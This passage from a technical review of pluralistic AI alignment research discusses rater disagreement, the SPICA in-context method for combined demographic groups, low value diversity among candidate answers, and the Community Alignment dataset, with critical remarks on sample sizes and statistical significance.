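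Each group was also defined by a single trait, so a Republican woman could use the Republican model or the women's model, or a developer could merge the two and hope the result suited her. The training treated each group's most common answer as correct and every other answer as wrong, even one that a large minority of the group had chosen.

### Keeping disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement among raters. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of toxicity ratings available under each method.

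| Method | Change in toxicity | Ratings available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | up to 1,761 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The amount of data explains some of the differences, especially the poor result for unanimous ratings.

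Averaging, like majority voting, reduces an answer's ratings to a single one, but it still achieved about 85% of the advantage of keeping them all. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1 but the average is 2.3, so the dissenting rating affects the result even though the average doesn't show who gave it. The experiment supports counting dissent, but it is weak evidence that training benefits from keeping each rating separate.

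The rating scale mattered too. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198, so the five-point scale was about 22% more effective than the binary one. But the binary version had less data because it left out neutral ratings. People gave only five-point ratings, which the researchers later converted to the other scales, so the experiment does not show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

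Toxicity scores also measure safety rather than pluralism. A model could improve its score by moving toward one group's idea of a polite answer, even if the other groups liked its answers less.

### Asking combined groups directly

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, collected ratings from combined groups instead of deriving their preferences. They grouped Americans by both party and religious participation, which gave four groups: religious and nonreligious Democrats, and religious and nonreligious Republicans. In all, 544 people rated how appropriate different kinds of answers were for prompts about values or controversial subjects.

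SPICA puts examples of a group's preferences into the prompt without retraining the model. An ordinary system of this kind picks examples that resemble the user's question. SPICA also considers two properties of the group's ratings, stability and contrast. Stability is high when members agree, and contrast is high when members rate some answers much better than others. The table shows both, calculated from the variance of the ratings, for two people who each rate a refusal and a direct answer from 1 to 5.

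| First person's ratings | Second person's ratings | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 0 (highest possible) | 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 (highest possible) | 0 |

The first example shows a clear group norm, the second shows disagreement, and the third shows indifference. SPICA learns how much weight to give similarity, stability and contrast for each group. But the study guaranteed only two raters per group for each prompt, so chance agreement between two people could look like a norm.

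New participants then rated GPT-4o's answers on a five-point scale. The table shows the change from its answers without any examples.

| Group | Ordinary examples | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Nonreligious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Nonreligious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Ordinary examples made the answers worse for both Republican groups, while SPICA made them slightly better for everyone. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. At most about 20 people from each group took part, and SPICA's overall advantage over ordinary examples was not statistically significant. The improvement of 0.16 for nonreligious Republicans was barely significant (p = 0.044), with no apparent correction for multiple comparisons. SPICA also showed the model both good and bad answers, while the ordinary system showed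 only good ones, which may explain some of the difference. With Llama 3 8B, SPICA's gain was close to zero.

Asking combined groups avoids the problem of composition, since the preferences used for a religious Republican come from other religious Republicans. Chen and colleagues did not compare these results with groups defined by party alone, so we don't know whether dividing the parties by religion helped. Party alone might have been enough, because in the results with ordinary examples the gap between parties was about 0.2 points, while religion made a difference of at most 0.04 within either party.

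The method is also hard to extend to many attributes. At the study's average of 136 raters per group, covering every combination of seven yes-or-no attributes would take about 17,400 raters. A developer could directly survey only the combinations that are common or likely to be unusual, and use additive estimates for the rest.

### Preferences missing from the candidate answers

All of these designs learn from people's reactions to particular answers, so they can miss a preference that none of the answers satisfies. For example, a grieving user might want a chatbot to mention religious faith. If the developer shows raters only secular answers, even a representative group of raters cannot reveal this preference.

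*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people chose among answers that expressed different values. The researchers classified the answers on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the models mostly gave secular and self-expressive answers in English.

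Developers usually collect candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers collected this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers together that would "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

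They then tried to train models toward each of the four values. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models were barely better than the originals, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the more varied candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. Another model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the models could learn these values, but not that people liked the results more.

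The problem may be worse for intersectional groups. Suppose members of a group want answers with two unusual features, which appear independently in 15% and 30% of candidate sets. An answer with both features can appear in at most 4.5% of sets (0.15 × 0.30). With the improved rates of 60% and 53%, the maximum is about 32%. A developer could therefore recruit many members of the group and still learn little about what makes their preferences distinctive.

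Meta, where most of the researchers worked, released Community Alignment, a dataset based on this method. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see when people disagree about the same answers. Because the typical person took part in 26 conversations, developers can also study individual preferences.

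The dataset includes groups of raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, totaling 2,215 people, an average of 443 per country. If those three attributes formed 40 combinations in a country, each would have only about 11 people. The dataset is therefore better suited to studying individuals and large groups than to studying most intersectional groups.

A developer can also learn from disagreement without group labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a collection of weighted reward functions, each of which leads to a different model. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, functions with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer then doesn't have to divide people into groups or combine their labels.

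But a method can match the percentage of people who hold each preference and still be wrong about which preferences the same people hold. Suppose half of a population prefers formal answers to informal ones, and half prefers religious answers to secular ones. The people who prefer formal answers could all prefer religious ones, or they could all prefer secular ones. If each comparison varies only formality or only religion, both populations produce the same 50% splits. To distinguish them, the developer would need to collect comparisons between answers that differ in both respects, or know which choices came from the same person. The method also has to find out which of the resulting models suits a new user.

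### Default answers and attempts to change them

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, including commercial ones, so their results also suggest what users of the time received by default. By their measure, the models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The secular and self-expressive tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and security-oriented answers in Hindi. A bilingual user who mentions no group might therefore get answers that reflect different values depending on the language of the question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

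The default was hard to change with a prompt in some of these experiments. Ten examples of preferred answers from ordinary candidate sets did little to move Llama models toward a chosen value, but ten from the more varied sets worked better. Users who customize an assistant by rating its usual answers could face the same problem, because they can't express a preference for an answer they have never seen. Chen and colleagues add that the safeguards built into models such as GPT-4o may limit how much examples in a prompt can change their answers.
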